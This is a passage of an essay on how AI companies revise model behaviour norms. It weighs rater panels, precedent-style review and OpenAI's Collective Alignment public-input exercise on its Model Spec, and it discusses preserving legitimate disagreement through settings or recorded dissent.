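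**Support across groups.** The proposal to decline fails this test because only 30% of raters from the first country support it. The old norm would fail too, since only 30% of the other raters support the joke. If the company required broad support only for changes, the old norm would stay in place without having met the same standard. A third option might pass, such as allowing jokes about a leader's decisions but not about their family or appearance.

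**A body entitled to change the norm should make the decision.** Which body that is depends on the raters' role. If they apply the designers' standards, their objection to a norm is a proposal for the designers to consider. If they represent the public, the broader pool has a better claim to set the norm than the first pool did, though the company still has to decide how to weigh each country.

The first two tests help establish what people think, and the last two concern whether their opinion should prevail. A panel could have full authority to change a norm even if it was tired, or none even if it was thoughtful and met every other test.

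### Separating application from revision

Schauer's *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* distinguishes following a precedent from drawing a helpful comparison. Someone who reasons by analogy can choose whichever past case seems useful, but a judge must follow a binding precedent even when they think it was wrong. Courts of appeals ease this constraint by letting the full court revise precedents that a panel must apply.

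An AI company could ask its panels to do the same. The new panel would apply the joke norm, record its objection and refer the norm to whoever can change it. Until then, the model would keep writing jokes that most of the current pool rejects. That delay is tolerable for jokes but not when the norm allows a dangerous dose, so the company also needs a faster procedure for urgent cases.

| Procedure | What starts a revision | Who decides | Main weakness |
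|---|---|---|---|
| Full-court review | A disputed decision | All or many of the panel members | Rare, and the result may follow the latest appointments |
| Scheduled guideline revision | A date | The guideline's owners | An error can last until the next date |
| Public consultation | A decision to ask | Usually still the company | The choice of questions and participants shapes the answer |

With scheduled revision, a company has time to retest a new judgment, and users and developers know when to expect changes. OpenAI updates its Model Spec less regularly. The updates in its release notes came 45 days apart in autumn 2025, but eight months passed between the December 2025 and August 2026 updates. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI wants to be able to revise the document without making it "an unstable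 moving target", and usually writes it to describe behavior it expects up to three months ahead.

### What OpenAI did with public input

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to let the public influence these revisions. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree, and explained the rankings. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

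The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, so it does not show how well the text itself matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. Past raters may therefore have affected how closely the Spec seemed to match new participants' views.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher could notice subtleties the automated method missed, such as the importance participants would place on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not read responses from a much larger public.

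The proposals then went through internal review. *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an article on the AI news site LLMBase, reports that OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. Despite substantial support, OpenAI declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also favored allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put off that decision until it had done more research. The September 2025 revision of the Spec included several improvements that OpenAI attributed to the exercise.

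A reasonable argument for rejecting a popular proposal was that participants ranked the answers to each prompt without necessarily considering wider effects, such as those of a campaign sending a million tailored messages. But OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the responses and made the final decision, and did not ask participants whether the resulting proposals reflected their views. The company itself says that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy.

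The exercise does well on some of the four tests, because participants gave reasons and OpenAI concentrated on preferences they shared. The exercise did not test persistence, and OpenAI says its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time. Participants also had to read English, so they could be another early pool whose views a broader pool would reject.

### Leaving some disagreement unsettled

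A company may not need to choose between the two views of political jokes. Xu and colleagues argue that legitimate disagreement is worth preserving for its own sake, not just to improve a model's performance. They don't count errors such as misread instructions and mistaken clicks as legitimate disagreement. When an institution must make a single decision, they recommend recording the competing views beside it, as courts do when they publish dissents. They also cite an experiment in which an AI mediator helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues by combining members' written opinions into a shared statement. Such a mediator might help the two groups of raters compromise on jokes.

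Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how much worse a single policy serves a minority than a policy designed for that minority would. A model that always declines would mostly underserve people who share the first country's taste in humor. A setting that lets users choose blunt political jokes would serve those people better and still treat users who make the same choice alike. OpenAI also raises the possibility of several defaults that reflect different value systems. A setting would not satisfy raters who think nobody should receive such jokes, so the company would still have to decide whether their objection should limit what other people can request.

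Peters's challenge to consistency for its own sake also applies to preserving disagreement for its own sake, because the resulting answers affect people. A user who asks about a second dose of painkiller gains nothing from an answer that preserves the range of raters' opinions if some of them are wrong about the drug.
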